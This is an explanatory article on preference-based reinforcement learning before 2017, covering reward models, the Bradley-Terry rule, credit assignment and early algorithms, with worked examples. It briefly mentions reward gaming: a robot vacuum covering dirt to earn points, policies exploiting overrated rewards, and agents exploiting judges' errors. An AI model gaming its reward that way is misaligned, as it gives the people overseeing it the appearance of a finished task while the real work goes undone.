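# Preference-based reinforcement learning before and after deep neural networks: what was new

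## What it means to learn a task from comparisons

Preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL) is a family of machine-learning methods in which an agent, such as a robot controller or a game-playing program, learns a task from judgements that one piece of behaviour is better than another. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent receives a number, called the reward, after every action and learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In PbRL, a judge, usually a person, picks the better of two pieces of behaviour instead of supplying rewards, and the agent has to work out the task from many such choices.

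Two groups independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a wider family of methods now best known from language models, grew out of it. The two names overlap. Researchers often cite *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) as a founding work of RLHF, though the paper uses the older name.

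### A decision process without a reward

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process. The process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R(s, a) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities don't depend on earlier states or actions.

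A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of choosing each action. Running a policy from start to finish produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on; a segment is a continuous stretch of one. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, each shrunk by the discount factor for every step of delay:

R(τ) = Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 received ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the return. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

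Preference-based reinforcement learning uses a decision process without a reward function. *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a preliminary survey by Wirth and Fürnkranz (2013), took this reward-free process from work on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, by Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), replaces the reward function with a judge. For any two trajectories τ₁ and τ₂, there is some probability that the judge prefers the first, written τ₁ ≻ τ₂. The preference is probabilistic because judges make mistakes. The learner has no access to this probability and receives only a finite list of the judge's answers.

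A judge could also compare two actions in the same state, or two states. Comparing actions simplifies learning, because the algorithm only has to pick the preferred action in each state, but the judge has to foresee each action's long-term consequences. With whole trajectories, the judge can see how things turned out, but the algorithm has to work out which actions led to the better outcome. Most methods use trajectories because they are easier to judge.

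### Why people wanted to avoid writing rewards

Wirth and colleagues list four troubles with hand-written rewards:

- The agent may collect the reward without doing the task. A robot vacuum cleaner that earns points when its camera sees no dirt can cover the dirt up.
- The same numbers often have to define the goal and guide the agent towards it, and the two jobs pull against each other.
- Some outcomes call for an infinite penalty, such as the death of a patient in a treatment-planning problem. The algorithms can't handle infinity, so the designer picks an arbitrary large number.
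- Where a task has several objectives, somebody has to fix the exchange rate between them, often without knowing it.

Specialists struggle with this too. Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. They then gave 30 experts a toy problem. An agent lives on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. The goal is for it to spend as many of 200 steps as possible not hungry. 53% of the experts wrote a reward function whose best policy was not the intended one. The typical mistake was to score each situation by how good it looked, forgetting that the algorithm adds up the scores. If the agent gets as much reward for being hungry but not thirsty as for being fed, it does best by standing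 at the water and drinking. One puzzle given to 30 people can't establish an error rate for the whole field, but this puzzle was about as easy as such problems get.

Demonstrations are the other obvious option, but they fail when nobody can perform the task, as with a robot whose many joints resemble no human body. To make a comparison, a judge only needs to recognise better behaviour. Christiano and colleagues also found that people in some domains gave comparisons more easily than absolute scores. Comparisons still do not guarantee a correct objective, and Kaufmann and colleagues note a continuing debate over whether agents will learn to exploit errors in the judges' judgement.

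### The loop

Some early methods searched for a policy directly from the preferences, or trained a classifier to predict which action the judge would favour. Most later ones go through a reward model, a function fitted to the preferences that scores states or state-action pairs (older papers call it a utility function). They start from some initial behaviour and a first batch of answers, then repeat four steps:

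1. Fit the reward model to all the answers collected so far.
2. Improve the policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the model's scores in place of the missing reward.
3. Run the new policy to generate new behaviour.
4. Pick pairs from that behaviour and ask the judge about them.

Wirth and Fürnkranz had already drawn a cycle of this kind in 2013 and noted that existing reinforcement learning methods could handle the policy step. Christiano and colleagues ran the parts at the same time rather than in turn. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) still describes RLHF as an iterative loop of data collection, reward modelling and policy optimisation.

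Using a reward model saves the judge a great deal of time, because the fitted model can score any amount of new behaviour without further questions to the judge. But the policy then optimises an estimated reward. Where the estimate is too high, the policy will tend to learn the overrated behaviour, a failure known as reward exploitation. Steps 3 and 4 are a partial defence, since they show the judge the behaviour that the current policy produces.

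### The credit assignment problem

The answer to a comparison carries at most one bit of information, but the reward model must score every state-action pair, and two 500-step trajectories contain 1,000 of them. Suppose one robot stumbles and then fetches the right cup, while another walks gracefully to the wrong table. The judge prefers the first, so the preferred trajectory includes the stumble. Wirth and Fürnkranz point out that a preference between whole trajectories does not carry over to their parts, because nobody knows how the omitted steps affected the judgement. If the trajectories start in different states, the judge may also be responding to the starting state rather than to anything the agent did.

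The usual remedy is an assumption. The judge's score for a trajectory is taken to be the sum of scores for its steps:

U(τ) = Σₜ u(sₜ, aₜ)

One comparison still can't separate the effect of the stumble from that of the cup. Over many comparisons, though, stumbles will appear in losing runs more often than expected by chance, and the fitted score for stumbling will fall. The sum is normally undiscounted (γ = 1), because a judge watching a finished run has no reason to care less about its later part.

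The assumption that a sum of per-step scores can exactly reproduce the judgement can be false. It fails if the judge sees something that the state description leaves out, or objects to a robot visiting the same shelf twice. Some methods avoid this by scoring only the whole trajectory, but they cannot use the standard algorithms that learn from a reward at each step. Showing the judge short segments helps in a different way, because each bit of information from the judge covers fewer steps. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds.

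### Four kinds of reward model

The kind of function chosen for the per-step score u(s, a) determines how far a judgement about one state carries over to others.

A tabular model stores a separate value for every state or state-action pair. It can represent any per-step reward on a small problem, but learning about one state doesn't improve its estimates for neighboring states.

A linear model describes each state-action pair by a fixed list of numbers, its features φ(s, a), and computes a weighted sum, u(s, a) = w · φ(s, a). As Wirth and Fürnkranz show, the table is a special case, with one feature per state-action pair that equals 1 there and 0 everywhere else. Linearity has a very convenient consequence for trajectories:

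U(τ) = Σₜ w · φ(sₜ, aₜ) = w · ψ(τ), where ψ(τ) = Σₜ φ(sₜ, aₜ)

A short list of feature totals represents a run of any length. Credit assignment then only requires finding a few weights, and whoever chose the features has already decided much of what matters in a run.

A kernel-based model scores a new state by its similarity to states already seen, as measured by a function called a kernel. The model is still linear, but in a very large implicit feature space, so its scores can be nonlinear in the original description of the state. The designer supplies the kernel instead of the full feature list.

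A deep model is a neural network with several layers that learns its own features from the preference data. In the year the first large experiments appeared, Wirth and colleagues judged that deep models scaled much better and could express more, but needed a large number of preferences.

### From scores to probabilities: the Bradley-Terry model

To fit any of these models, the learner needs a rule that connects scores to answers. The most common one is older than reinforcement learning. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons:

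P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(U(τ₂) − U(τ₁)))

The probability is 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.73 with a lead of 1, 0.88 with a lead of 2 and 0.95 with a lead of 3. Christiano and colleagues compare this rule to the Elo ratings of chess, where the gap between two players' points predicts how often the stronger one wins. Only the gap matters, so adding the same constant to the score of every step doesn't change the probability when both segments have the same length.

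Fitting then means choosing the parameters that make the observed answers most probable. For a linear model, this is logistic regression on the difference between the two feature lists, where every local optimum is also a global one. That isn't guaranteed for a deep network, though gradient descent works on the same formula. *UBP2* (2026), a method for learning more from a limited number of queries, still uses this formula, with the rewards summed over each segment.

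Bradley-Terry computes each pairwise probability from two separate scores, one for each outcome, so it cannot represent a judge who consistently prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) uses a more general object, a "preference margin" that assigns a number to each pair of outcomes. The number is positive when the judge prefers the first outcome and zero when the judge is indifferent.

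### A worked example with two features

Take a delivery robot and a linear reward model with two trajectory features: parcels delivered, and doors closed behind it. In trajectory A the robot delivers three parcels and closes one door, so its features are (3, 1). In trajectory B they are (1, 2). The judge prefers A. If the answer is correct, then

3w₁ + w₂ > w₁ + 2w₂, which simplifies to 2w₁ − w₂ > 0

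Each possible pair of weights is a point on a plane. The line 2w₁ = w₂ runs through the origin, and the answer eliminates everything on one side of it, exactly half of all directions. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2026) measures such cuts in bits. Halving the remaining possibilities counts as one bit, and the bits add up from round to round. The remaining pairs still include some that reward closing doors, some that punish it, and even some that punish delivering parcels, provided they punish closing doors more than twice as heavily.

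Next the judge sees C, with features (1, 3), and D, with features (2, 1), and prefers C, which adds the constraint 2w₂ − w₁ > 0. Together the two answers imply that both weights are positive and each is less than twice the other. The robot should therefore deliver parcels and close doors, and the relative value of the two is roughly known.

| Answers so far | Directions still possible | Share of all directions |
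|---|---|---|
| None | 360° | 100% |
| A over B | 180° | 50% |
| A over B, then C over D | 36.9° | 10% |
| A over B, then D over C | 143.1° | 40% |

The second answer luckily gave 2.3 bits. If the judge had preferred D, it would have given a third of a bit, and the average, weighted by the probability of each answer, is about 0.7 bits. Mirenzi and Admoni note that a learner choosing its own questions can never expect more than one bit per answer, and that it gets one bit by asking questions that split the remaining possibilities evenly. Comparing (2, 3) with (1, 1) would have done so here. Comparing (5, 0) with (1, 2) would have added no information if the first answer was correct, because it draws the first line again.

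In *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove that in the basic version of a scheme with hard cuts, a single false answer permanently removes the true reward. Under Bradley-Terry, an answer counts against the weights that disagree with it but doesn't eliminate them. The weights (0, 1), which count only doors, give the observed choice of A over B a probability of 0.27, while equal weights (1, 1) give it 0.73. Doubling the equal weights to (2, 2) doesn't change the ranking but raises the probability to 0.88, so the overall size of the weights represents how reliable the judge is. Xie and colleagues argue that this softer treatment still isn't enough when a large share of the answers is wrong.

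A task with more features takes more answers to learn. In Mirenzi and Admoni's analysis, the number of bits needed to estimate the weights closely grows in proportion to the number of features. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) proves that even randomly chosen comparisons shrink the set of possible rewards exponentially. When the parameters of a neural network replace the two weights, each answer still cuts the space of possible values, as Xie and colleagues describe, but along a curved boundary and in far more dimensions. The network is also no longer given the totals (3, 1) and (1, 2), so it has to learn that parcels and doors are what matter.

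The linear and kernel-based methods used up to 2016 and the neural method of 2017 share the loop described above. Christiano and colleagues write that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as two earlier methods with linear rewards. They describe their key contribution as scaling human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning and using it to learn much more complex behaviour. What is new, then, if only the class of functions changes?

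## 2011 to 2015: the first algorithms and their hand-built features

Two groups introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011, at the same European machine-learning conference. One group fitted a function that scores whole trajectories, while the other trained classifiers to predict which of two actions is better in a given state. Wirth and colleagues later grouped algorithms by whether they learn a reward model, a preference relation between actions, or a policy directly. The boundaries between these classes are partly a matter of judgment. In their 2013 survey, Wirth and Fürnkranz used only two classes and put the action classifiers in with the reward models.

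### Learning a policy without a reward model

In 2012 Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, had the agent search for the policy that the judge has in mind. They assume that the judge prefers whichever trajectory looks more like that target. To compare two trajectories, they take the distance between the states plus the distance between the actions at each step, and add these up. Write d(τ, θ) for the average distance between a trajectory τ and the runs that a policy with parameters θ produces from the same starting state. If θ were the judge's target, the probability of preferring τ₁ would be

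P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂ | θ) = Φ((d(τ₂, θ) − d(τ₁, θ)) / σ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the one in the Bradley-Terry model, and σ is the amount of noise in the judge's answers. With σ = 1 and average distances of 2 to τ₁ and 3 to τ₂, the probability is 0.84.

The algorithm uses Bayes' rule to assign each policy a probability based on the answers. It starts from a prior that favours small parameters and multiplies it by the probability of the answers so far under each policy. The resulting distribution has no simple formula, so the algorithm samples from it with a random walk that follows the gradient towards more probable policies. It keeps the most probable sample as the learned policy.

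Wilson and colleagues proposed two rules for choosing queries. Under "query by disagreement", the agent draws a starting state, draws two policies from its current distribution over policies, and asks the judge to compare their runs if they differ by more than a threshold. Under "expected belief change", it prepares a batch of such pairs, calculates how far each possible answer would shift that distribution, and picks the pair with the largest expected shift. Expected belief change did slightly better on three of four test problems, but took about ten times as long to compute.

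The four problems were swinging a two-link robot into a handstand (12 policy parameters), driving an underpowered car out of a valley (16), balancing a pole on a cart (12) and keeping a bicycle upright (100). The policies were linear, scoring each action by a weighted sum of state features and giving higher-scoring actions a higher probability. The algorithm learned the target policy on all four problems, even from random queries. On the two-link robot, 25 random queries were enough. On the car, more than 500 random queries did only as well as 50 chosen by expected belief change, because many randomly drawn policies drive the car in nearly the same way and comparing them gives very little information.

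These results are good, but a simulated judge answered every query. It computed its answers from a hand-designed target policy, using the same distance function that the learner assumed, which is about the most favourable test possible. A person who cares more about one dropped glass than a hundred small deviations in arm position would not fit the model, and Wirth and colleagues note that a meaningful distance is hard to define in many domains.

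Wilson and colleagues showed the judge only short stretches of behaviour, five years before the short clips of 2017, which matters for the later dispute about novelty. The stretches were 10 or 20 steps long on most problems and 300 on the bicycle, where 300 steps last only a few seconds. Wilson and colleagues presented this as an improvement on the 2011 method, which needed trajectories long enough to characterise a whole policy.

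In work from 2013 and 2014, Busa-Fekete and co-authors used an algorithm that needs no distance function. As Wirth and colleagues describe it, the algorithm keeps a set of candidate policies and has the judge compare runs from pairs of them. The share of comparisons a policy wins is an estimate of how likely it is to beat the other. A statistical bound determines when a candidate has lost often enough to be dropped, and an evolutionary search produces new candidates from the survivors. If two runs are incomparable, each policy gets half a win.

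The method needs a very large number of answers. Under Hoeffding's inequality, which the method uses, it takes 185 comparisons to estimate one pair's win rate to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, though a clearly inferior policy can drop out much sooner. The answers can't be reused for the next generation because there is no reward model to carry over.

### Learning which action is better

The action classifiers came from Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012), in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning: A Formal Framework and a Policy Iteration Algorithm*, the full version of their 2011 conference paper. They started from approximate policy iteration, an existing method that trains a classifier to name the best action in each state, and changed what the classifier learns from. Each round of their algorithm has four steps:

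1. Draw a sample of states.
2. In each state, try each action in turn: take it once, then follow the current policy to the end. Repeat these trial runs, known as roll-outs, several times.
3. Compare the roll-outs for every pair of actions. Where one action is significantly better, record that it beats the other in this state.
4. Train a model on these records to rank the actions in any state. The new policy takes the top-ranked action.

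The ranking model has one classifier for each pair of actions, so 136 classifiers for 17 actions, and it combines their votes to rank the actions. In the first experiments, each classifier was a multilayer perceptron, a small neural network, with the default settings of a standard software package. It took two numbers as input, such as the angle and angular velocity of a pole.

Pairwise records make better use of the roll-outs. The original method learns from a state only if one action beats all the others, which becomes rare as the number of actions grows. With nine actions on the pole-balancing problem, the original method could use 27% of the sampled states, while the preference version could use 78%. On the underpowered car problem, the figures were 15% and 54%. As the number of actions rose from 3 to 17, the original method found a satisfactory policy less and less often, while the preference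 version's best success rate hardly changed.

In these experiments the preferences came from the tasks' ordinary numeric rewards, so that the two methods could be compared fairly. A second study, on a simulated cancer treatment, did not use a total score. The state consists of the tumour's size and the treatment's toxicity so far, and each month the policy picks one of four doses. Earlier researchers had needed four thresholds and eight utility scores to write a reward for this problem, including a penalty of 60 for the patient's death. Fürnkranz and colleagues instead ranked survival above death and, between two survivors, preferred the course whose peak toxicity and final tumour size were both no greater than the other's. If each course is better on one measure, the pair yields no preference. On 200 new simulated patients, the learned policy had a lower death rate than random dosing or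 any constant dose. The classifiers in this study were linear.

A human judge could not have supplied that training data. Four actions make six pairs, and the algorithm compared ten pairs of roll-outs for each pair of actions, so every sampled state required 60 comparisons. A hundred states would need 6,000 in each round. Step 2 also needs a simulator, because a physical robot can't start from any chosen state.

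A later version of Wirth and Fürnkranz's algorithm uses each answer to update several states. If two trajectories pass through the same state but take different actions, the algorithm estimates the probability that this choice caused the preference, and it updates all such states at once. It therefore needs fewer answers, but its estimates are tabular and do not carry over to similar states.

### Fitting a linear score with a ranking SVM

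In swarm robotics the desired behaviour belongs to the whole group, so it's hard to demonstrate it or to say what reward a single robot should get. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) gave this as the motivation for the loop the same researchers had introduced in 2011. In each round the expert compares the robot's new demonstration with the best one so far.

A clustering algorithm groups the robot's sensor and motor readings as they arrive, and a trajectory's features are the fractions of time it spends in each cluster. These features are not quite hand-built, because the clustering needs no knowledge of the task. But the clusters depend only on which readings resemble each other, and the expert's answers never change them. If a harmless situation and a disastrous one fall into the same cluster, the model gives them the same score however many answers it receives.

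The score of a trajectory is a weighted sum of its features, w · ψ(τ). A ranking support vector machine (ranking SVM), an existing tool for learning to sort items, finds the weights by solving this problem:

minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ, subject to w · ψ(preferred) − w · ψ(other) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every answer i

Each preferred trajectory should lead by at least 1. The slack ξᵢ measures how far an answer falls short of that margin, and the constant C sets how heavily slack is penalized. Among weights with equal total slack, the first term selects the smallest. The loss for a single answer is therefore max(0, 1 − gap), where the gap is the preferred trajectory's lead. A lead of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.5, a deficit of 1 gives a loss of 2, and a lead of 1 or more gives no loss. A Bradley-Terry fit would still improve slightly if a lead of 3 widened.

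In the delivery robot example, the judge preferred (3, 1) to (1, 2), where the numbers count parcels delivered and doors closed. The smallest weights that give the winner a lead of 1 are 0.4 for a parcel and −0.2 for a door, so after one answer the model penalises closing doors. The judge's answer doesn't require this penalty, which results from choosing the smallest weights that satisfy the constraint. Once the judge also prefers (1, 3) to (2, 1), both weights become 1. With so few answers, the result depends heavily on the preference for small weights.

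The hinge loss was the most common loss function in the early reward models that Wirth and colleagues list. It assigns no probability to the judge's answer, so it can't represent how reliable the judge is.

### Choosing which policy to show next

The fitted weights have a blind spot. A cluster that no demonstration has visited gets a weight of zero, so the model never rewards the robot for trying something new. In 2011 Akrour and colleagues dealt with this by adding a bonus for policies that visit different states from earlier ones. In 2012 they replaced the bonus with a criterion from research on recommendation systems, the expected utility of selection. It takes all the weights that agree with the answers so far, known as the version space, and scores a new trajectory τ against the current best τ* as

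EUS(τ) = E[max(w · ψ(τ), w · ψ(τ*))]

The average covers the whole version space. It uses the value of the better of the two trajectories, because after the query the agent will keep whichever one the expert prefers.

Suppose that only two sets of weights for the delivery robot remain, (3, 2) and (2, 3), and that both are equally likely. The best run so far has features (2, 2) and scores 10 either way. Compare two candidates for the next demonstration:

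| Candidate | Score under (3, 2) | Score under (2, 3) | Average score | Expected utility of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 11 | 9 | 10 | 10.5 |
| (4, 0) | 12 | 8 | 10 | 11 |

The candidates and the current best all have the same average score. The two queries also provide the same number of bits, because either would reveal which weights are right. The expected utility of selection is higher for (4, 0), because the improvement is larger if the expert prefers it. This criterion suits an agent that needs a good policy soon and doesn't need to learn the expert's preferences exactly.

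Computing the true average over many dimensions takes too much computation, so Akrour and colleagues approximated it. They solved the SVM problem twice, once assuming that the new trajectory wins and once assuming that it loses. They used each solution to represent its half of the version space, with a rough estimate of that half's probability. In an artificial test with 10 to 100 features, the approximation became less accurate as the number of features grew, and its advantage over random choice disappeared.

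They then tested the full method on the underpowered car and on a version of the cancer problem with continuous doses. A program answered the queries. In the cancer problem, it preferred the treatment that ended with the lower sum of tumour size and toxicity. They compared the method with inverse reinforcement learning, which was given a good demonstration at the start and found an optimal policy after two rounds on the cancer problem and about seven on the car. The preference method caught up after 15 rounds on both, having received one bit per round. A general-purpose evolutionary search without a preference model did not catch up during the test. These results were typical. According to Wirth and colleagues, the best methods of the period needed 5 to 40 preferences to find an optimal policy in the classic toy domains.

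In 2014, Akrour and co-authors published a new method that allowed for an expert who makes mistakes. According to Wirth and colleagues, it replaced the single set of SVM weights with a probability distribution over weights. The scores were still linear in the features. In the method's noise model, the chance of a correct answer rises linearly with the difference between two trajectories, up to a threshold beyond which the expert makes no mistakes. The threshold is uncertain, so the method averages over its possible values.

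### Neural networks, trees and Gaussian processes before 2016

Some early work used neural networks as well as linear models. In 2012, Akrour and colleagues ran experiments with neural network policies that had one hidden layer, with 37 parameters for the car task and 397 for the cancer treatment task. In 2014, Akrour and co-authors used a neural policy to balance a bicycle. Fürnkranz and colleagues trained multilayer perceptrons directly on preferences.

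These networks were used differently from the one in the 2017 experiments. Akrour and colleagues used a network to produce behaviour and a linear function of that behaviour to score it. They kept the network out of the preference model because a small change in its weights can make a robot turn left instead of right at an obstacle and end up somewhere else entirely, so a judge's opinion doesn't vary smoothly with the weights. They also argued that a few dozen answers were too few to fit a much richer model. The perceptrons of Fürnkranz and colleagues did fit the preferences, but they only ranked the actions within one state and didn't produce a reward that a standard reinforcement learning algorithm could add up over time.

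Two other groups made the score itself non-linear. In 2014, Gritsenko and Berenson turned the preferences into a ranking of trajectories, then trained either regression trees to predict how many ranks apart two trajectories lie or decision trees to predict the rank as a category. Wirth and colleagues object that treating ranks as numbers assumes that neighbouring ranks are equally far apart, while treating them as categories ignores that rank 2 is closer to rank 3 than to rank 9.

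In 2015, Kupcsik and co-authors trained a real robot arm to hand a bottle to a person who was sitting, walking or running. People judged the handovers by comparing two attempts or rating one from 1 to 10, and mixing the two kinds of feedback worked better. From this feedback, the method learned a Gaussian process, a kernel-based model that also gives the uncertainty of each score. The model scored a policy from its parameters and a description of the situation, so it could evaluate a new policy without moving the arm. Performance levelled off after about 80 policy updates, averaged over five trials. Wirth and colleagues could not determine how many preferences this took or how close the result was to the best possible. Gaussian processes need far more data and computation as the number of inputs grows, which limits the method to policies with few parameters.

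None of the pre-2016 methods in Wirth and colleagues' survey used a neural network as the reward model, although all the components needed to do so had already appeared in separate papers.

### What the designer had to supply

Wirth and colleagues record what each algorithm requires before it can start. Every method in their survey from 2011 to 2015 has at least one entry:

| Method | What it fitted to the answers | What it required in advance |
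|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues | A distribution over policies | A policy with a fixed list of parameters; a simulator that can start in any state |
| Busa-Fekete and co-authors | A ranking of policies | A policy with a fixed list of parameters |
| Fürnkranz and colleagues | A ranking of actions | A simulator that can start in any state; a discrete set of actions |
| Akrour and colleagues, 2011 and 2012 | A linear score | A policy with a fixed list of parameters |
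| Akrour and co-authors, 2014 | A linear score with a noise model | A policy with a fixed list of parameters, or a stock of recorded experience |
| Gritsenko and Berenson | Trees | Known dynamics |
| Kupcsik and co-authors | A Gaussian process | A policy with a fixed list of parameters |

Known dynamics means that the algorithm has the transition function and can predict where an action will lead. This is realistic for a board game but usually not for a robot among people, where a planner will exploit small errors in the model and produce movements that fail on the real machine.

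These methods have a fixed list of parameters, as a neural network does, but the way they search it limits how long it can be. An evolutionary search tries a set of parameters, scores the whole run with one number, and then tries another set. It doesn't use the fact that the run consisted of hundreds of separate decisions. Wirth and colleagues put the practical limit at around a hundred parameters. The limit is not strict, since one network had 397, but that network had only two inputs and one output.

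Nearly all the algorithms also needed both trajectories in a query to begin in the same state. Wilson and colleagues used a simulator to start both trajectories from a state they chose. The 2012 method of Akrour and colleagues compared each demonstration with the best one so far, so every demonstration in the experiment had to start in the same state.

The features were the hardest of these demands to escape, as some of the larger experiments show. Jain and co-authors, in 2013 and 2015, taught a simulated robot 35 household tasks, such as carrying a glass of water past a laptop. The user picked the best of five proposed movements, and the algorithm shifted its weights towards the features of the preferred movement and away from those of the other:

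w ← w + α(ψ(preferred) − ψ(other))

After 20 rounds of feedback, the learned scores reached between 0.78 and 0.93 on a standard measure of ranking quality, where 1 is perfect. But a person first had to choose which properties of a movement to measure. If distance to the nearest electronic device isn't among them, the robot can't learn from feedback to keep water away from a laptop as such.

In chess, by contrast, researchers had many preferences and few features. Experts often annotate published games with symbols for good moves, blunders and winning positions, and Wirth and Fürnkranz, in work from 2012 and 2015, turned these symbols into preferences between positions. Their learned evaluation functions came close to the quality of a near-optimal hand-written one, but the best results took 2.12 million preferences to weight just 15 predefined features. Even with millions of preferences, these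 methods could only adjust the weights of features their designers had chosen, so a shortage of preferences was not the only reason feature sets were small.

Non-linear models eased this limit slightly. A tree can learn that speed matters only near a person, but someone still has to supply speed and nearness as inputs. In 2016, Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann removed the need for known dynamics and for a policy with few parameters, but still used fixed features.

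## 2016: the model-free method of Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann

Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann (2016), in *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, set out to learn continuous control, such as how much torque to apply to a joint, from a few dozen preferences. Their method is model-free, which means the agent learns from the steps it has taken and doesn't need a formula or simulator to predict the next state. It also drops the short, fixed list of policy parameters that most earlier methods searched over. The reward model is still a weighted sum of features, and the judge's answers never change those features.

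The algorithm follows the usual loop of fitting the reward model, improving the policy, running the policy to collect trajectories, and asking the judge for a preference. Each pass adds ten trajectories, and each pass after the first adds one preference.

### A reward that is linear only in its weights

The model scores a state s as r(s) = w · φ(s). This formula doesn't include actions, so the model can't penalise a robot for using too much force unless the state reflects that force.

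The form comes from inverse reinforcement learning. In 2000 Ng and Russell looked for a reward under which a demonstrated policy is worth more than any other policy. If the reward is linear, each such comparison becomes a linear inequality on the weights. Wirth and colleagues compare trajectories instead of policies, and use the judge's answers where Ng and Russell assumed that the demonstrator was right. This removes the need for a known transition function. The features that a policy will collect depend on how the environment responds to it, but anyone can add up the features of a finished run. For answer number k, the model's score difference is

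dₖ = w · (ψ(preferred) − ψ(other))

and the weights agree with the judge if dₖ is positive.

The paper's formula for ψ(τ) discounts later steps, and the experiments used γ = 0.98. With this discount, the 50th step counts 37% as much as the first, and the 300th counts for almost nothing. But the simulated judge added up the true rewards without a discount. In their 2017 survey, Wirth and colleagues write that all methods of this kind score trajectories with γ = 1, so it is unclear whether the experiments used the discounted or undiscounted sum for ψ(τ).

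On a grid of 25 squares, the method uses one feature per square and can represent any reward that depends only on the square. In continuous tasks it uses radial basis functions, which are bumps centred on points cⱼ:

φⱼ(s) = exp(−‖s − cⱼ‖² / 2h²)

The centres are sampled from the agent's experience, and h sets the width of the bumps. For a pendulum whose angle is 0 when upright, a feature with its centre at 0 and h = 1 equals 1 at the top, 0.61 at one radian to either side and 0.14 at two radians. A positive weight on this feature makes the reward highest at the top and lower on both sides, which no weight on the angle itself could do. The reward is therefore linear in the weights but not in the state.

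These features don't require deciding beforehand that distance to a laptop matters, but someone still has to choose the width of the bumps and how to measure the distance between states. Wirth and colleagues tuned the width and number of bumps once per task.

### The linear program and its flaw

The paper offers two ways of fitting the weights. The cheaper one adapts Ng and Russell's linear program:

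maximise Σₖ c(dₖ), subject to −1 ≤ wⱼ ≤ 1 for every weight

where c(x) = x if x is positive and 2x otherwise. A violated answer therefore costs twice as much as an equally large margin earns. Without the bounds on the weights, the program could raise its total forever by multiplying all the weights by a larger number.

In the delivery robot example, the judge first preferred 3 parcels and 1 closed door to 1 parcel and 2 closed doors. From this answer, the linear program gives parcels a weight of 1 and doors a weight of −1. The ranking SVM's weights had the same signs but were smaller in size, at 0.4 and −0.2. With a single answer, the linear program sets every weight to one of its limits. In a continuous task, each bump would get +1 if the preferred run spent more time near it and −1 if the other run did. Later answers correct these weights. Once the judge also prefers 1 parcel and 3 closed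 doors to 2 parcels and 1 closed door, both weights in the robot example become 1, as they did with the SVM.

A more serious weakness is that the program may violate one of the judge's answers to gain a wide margin on another. For example, differences of +3 and −1 score 3 − 2 = 1, while differences of +0.4 and +0.4 score 0.8, even though only the second pair agrees with the judge both times.

This can happen even when some weights satisfy every answer. Suppose the judge prefers (6, 1) to (1, 1), which is five more parcels for the same number of doors, and then prefers (1, 2) to (3, 1), giving up two parcels to have one more door closed:

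| Weights (parcel, door) | First difference | Second difference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 1) | 2 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| (1, 1) | 5 | −1 | 5 − 2 = 3 |

The program returns (1, 1), which achieves the best score possible within the bounds. A closed door then counts for as much as one parcel, though the judge has shown that a closed door is worth more than two parcels. The ideal objective would count violated answers, but Wirth and colleagues point out that the linear program can only approximate it.

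### The Bayesian fit

Their second method comes closer to counting. It gives each answer a likelihood that mixes a step function with a sigmoid, the S-shaped curve of the Bradley-Terry model. With n answers in total,

P(answer k | w) = (n − 1)/n · [dₖ > 0] + 1/n · 1/(1 + exp(−m·dₖ))

The square bracket equals 1 if the weights agree with the answer and 0 if they don't, and m sets the steepness of the sigmoid. For n = 4 and m = 1:

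| Difference dₖ | Step part | Sigmoid part | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.238 | 0.988 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.156 | 0.906 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.094 | 0.094 |
| −3 | 0 | 0.012 | 0.012 |

Raising the difference from −0.5 to 0.5 multiplies the likelihood of an answer almost tenfold, but raising it from 0.5 to 3 barely changes the likelihood. The likelihood of all the answers together is the product of their individual likelihoods.

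Wirth and colleagues conclude that satisfying one more answer always raises the likelihood more than widening the margins does. This holds when some set of weights satisfies every answer. It can fail when the answers contradict one another, because the likelihood of a violated answer can be arbitrarily close to zero. With four answers, two violations of 0.1 each together contribute a factor of 0.014, while a single violation of 5 contributes 0.0017. The factors for the satisfied answers all lie between 0.875 and 1, so they can't reverse the order. The fit would therefore violate two answers slightly rather than one badly.

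The algorithm combines this likelihood with a normal prior centred on zero for each weight, which stops the weights from growing without limit. Like the method of Wilson and colleagues, it then draws samples from the resulting distribution, in this case by elliptical slice sampling. The sampler takes the current weights and a random draw from the prior, and treats them as two points on an ellipse through the space of weights. It sets a random threshold below the current likelihood, then tries points on the ellipse, closer and closer to the current weights, until one has a likelihood above the threshold. Elliptical slice sampling works for any likelihood as long as the prior is normal. In the experiments, the algorithm discarded the first 100,000 samples and used the next 100,000.

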